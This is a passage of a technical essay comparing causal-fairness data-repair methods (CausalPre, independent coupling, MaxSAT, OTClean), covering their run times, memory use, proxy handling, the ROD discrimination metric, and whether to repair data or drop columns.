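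CausalPre puts the label in its own group, with a limited number of the permitted attributes most closely related to it. It then generates new records. In the example, it draws V₁ and V₂ together, then V₃ and V₄ given V₁, then V₅ and V₆ given V₄, and finally the label.

### Run times and memory

In 2019, Salimi and colleagues ran their methods on ten attributes of the Adult dataset, and Pirhadi and colleagues reran those methods in 2024 along with OTClean. The two sets of runs used different machines and attributes, so the columns aren't directly comparable.

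| Method | Adult, 2019 | Adult, 2024 | COMPAS, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent coupling | 12 s | 66 s | 6 s |
| Matrix factorisation | 20 s | 66 s | 7 s |
| MaxSAT | 30–40 s | 700 s | 1,227 s |
| OTClean, fast version | – | 1,229–1,279 s | 337–848 s |
| OTClean, quadratic program | – | no result | 2 s |

The fast version of OTClean took more than five minutes on COMPAS, while the quadratic program took two seconds, so the fast version is worth using only when there are too many combinations of values for the quadratic program to handle.

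Zheng and colleagues ran their tests on a machine with 256 GB of memory. CausalPre processed Census-KDD, which has 28 attributes and about 196,000 records, in under two minutes. MaxSAT hadn't finished after eight hours with 32 parallel threads, and OTClean ran out of memory on both Census-KDD and Adult.

The failure on Adult probably comes from using finer categories. Pirhadi and colleagues repaired the same dataset in about 20 minutes, but with an average of 5.4 values per attribute instead of 13.3. OTClean's plan pairs each combination of values in the data with every possible combination and needs an entry for each pair. Its size depends much less on the number of records than on the number of possible combinations. Six attributes with 5.4 values each require at most about 640 million entries, or 5 GB. With 13 values each, there are 4.8 million possible combinations, and a plan covering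 32,561 distinct records would need more than a terabyte.

On synthetic data with 60 million records, matrix factorisation ran out of memory at 20 attributes, while CausalPre handled 70. CausalPre's memory use and running time rose steadily with the number of attributes.

### How much of this comes from the approximation?

The published settings suggest that CausalPre's overlapping groups did not affect its results on Adult and COMPAS. The maximum group size was 12 for Adult, which has 12 features besides income, and seven for COMPAS, which has seven features besides the label. In both cases, one group contained all of these features, so no approximation was needed. Census-KDD needed only two groups, each with up to 21 of the 27 features.

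Without the approximation, CausalPre has the same target as Capuchin's independent coupling would if the unmarked attributes were also treated as admissible. Zheng and colleagues compared CausalPre with MaxSAT and matrix factorisation, but not with independent coupling, which was the fastest of these three methods in 2019.

It also isn't clear to me why a developer who only wants fair training data would approximate the feature distribution. The target leaves that distribution unchanged, so one could keep each record's features and redraw only the label from people with the same permitted attributes. Even with 60 million records, this would take little more than sorting them, and it would never create an implausible combination of features.

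Redrawing labels can leave bias in the data, however, and this also affects CausalPre. On Adult, the label group can include all the permitted attributes. With that many attributes, a large share of people probably have a combination that nobody else has. The only label available for such a person is their own, so the new data keep it, along with any bias in it. The independence condition then holds exactly, but only because there is nobody to compare the person with. Across many such people, a logistic regression can still associate being male with higher earnings. This may be why Zheng and colleagues found less discrimination when they put fewer attributes in the groups, though predictive performance fell by up to 2.6%.

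### When nobody marks a proxy

Zheng and colleagues say that CausalPre guarantees justifiable fairness. But their proof assumes that no causal path leads from the sensitive attribute to any unmarked attribute, and CausalPre doesn't check this.

If the employer in the hiring example forgets to mark hobbies, CausalPre preserves their influence, just as if the employer had wrongly labelled them admissible. Capuchin treats every unmarked attribute as inadmissible, so forgetting to mark one would reduce accuracy rather than fairness.

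CausalPre's default has the advantage that harmless attributes like the training course can still influence the label. A developer could keep this advantage with less risk by first testing each unmarked attribute, as SeqSel does in its first phase, and marking any that fail as inadmissible. With 28 attributes, that seems safer than relying on somebody to notice every proxy.

### What the discrimination score measures

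Most of these papers measure discrimination with the ratio of observational discrimination (ROD), which Salimi and colleagues introduced. For people with admissible attributes a, it is the odds of a positive prediction in one group divided by the odds in the other:

ROD(a) = [P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0, a) × P(Ŷ = 0 | S = 1, a)] / [P(Ŷ = 0 | S = 0, a) × P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1, a)]

A value of one means that the groups have the same odds. To combine the ratios for all values of a, Salimi and colleagues use standard methods for pooling odds ratios, while the other two papers take a plain average.

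The choice of how to combine the departments' odds ratios can change whether we find discrimination. At College I, the example from the beginning, the odds of getting into the first department are 4 for men and 0.25 for women, so the odds ratio is 16. In the second department, the ratio is 1/16. The standard pooling formulas combine these into exactly 1, which would mean no discrimination, although the college does discriminate. A plain average gives about 8.

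College II has the opposite problem. It is fair, but the ratio is infinite in the first department, which admitted all its men, and 3.2 in the second. Like conditional statistical parity, ROD measures association given A, not a causal effect. It can therefore indicate discrimination when the association comes only from conditioning on a collider, and it can miss effects that cancel each other out.

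ROD can still reveal gaps worth investigating. On COMPAS, Salimi and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval for ROD was 0.7 to 0.9 for actual reoffending and 0.3 to 0.5 for the COMPAS score. Prior convictions and charge severity therefore explained much more of the racial gap in reoffending than of the gap in scores. Two older repair methods, which aim for demographic parity, made ROD worse on a simplified version of the same data.

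On Census-KDD, CausalPre reduced Zheng and colleagues' version of ROD by 77% with logistic regression, 69% with a random forest and 59% with a neural network. Predictive performance fell by less than 0.7%. The remaining 23% to 41% is hard to interpret. Some of it could come from unmarked proxies or from labels that didn't change, but some could come from fair attributes like the training course, which is related to sex among people with the same test score.

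### Repairing data or dropping columns

After independent coupling, a good model should make the same predictions as one trained on the admissible attributes alone, because the repair leaves P(Y | A) unchanged. For CausalPre's target, a good model should make the same predictions as one trained on both the admissible and the unmarked attributes.

Yet several of the papers report that repaired data give more accurate models than dropping the columns. Salimi and colleagues attribute this, in their own results, to enforcing the condition only approximately. On Adult, a partial MaxSAT repair removed almost half of the measured bias and reduced accuracy by only 1%. The extra accuracy comes from dependence that the repair left in place. This can be a reasonable compromise, but the guarantee doesn't apply when the condition holds only approximately.

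The comparison by Zheng and colleagues is also inconclusive. They call a repair valid if it predicts at least as well as dropping the columns and contains no more discrimination than the original data. A repair that is slightly more accurate than dropping the columns but much less fair can therefore pass. CausalPre was the only method that passed in every case, and its accuracy advantage probably comes at least partly from labels it reproduced unchanged.

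Some developers may deliberately want to trade some fairness for accuracy. In 2019, Salimi and colleagues called for more research on approximate repairs that do this. CausalPre+, a variant of CausalPre, does it by mixing the fair distribution with the original one. It worked well on COMPAS when the fair distribution made up 83% to 95% of the mixture, but on Adult and Census-KDD, even 99% could leave some discrimination.

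Dropping the columns seems better to me than repairing the data for a developer who trains a single model and wants the full guarantee. It takes no computation, and the model can't use a column it doesn't have. An imperfect classifier trained on repaired data can still use those columns, as the linear regression in the earlier example did when it gave weight to football.

Repair is more useful when an organisation releases data and can't control what others do with it. Researchers could still use the repaired data to study how hobbies vary with sex, which they couldn't if the organisation had removed those columns. But they could no longer study the discrimination. If College I released its records after independent coupling, its first department would appear to have admitted 32% of men and 32% of women, when it really admitted 80% of men and 20% of women.
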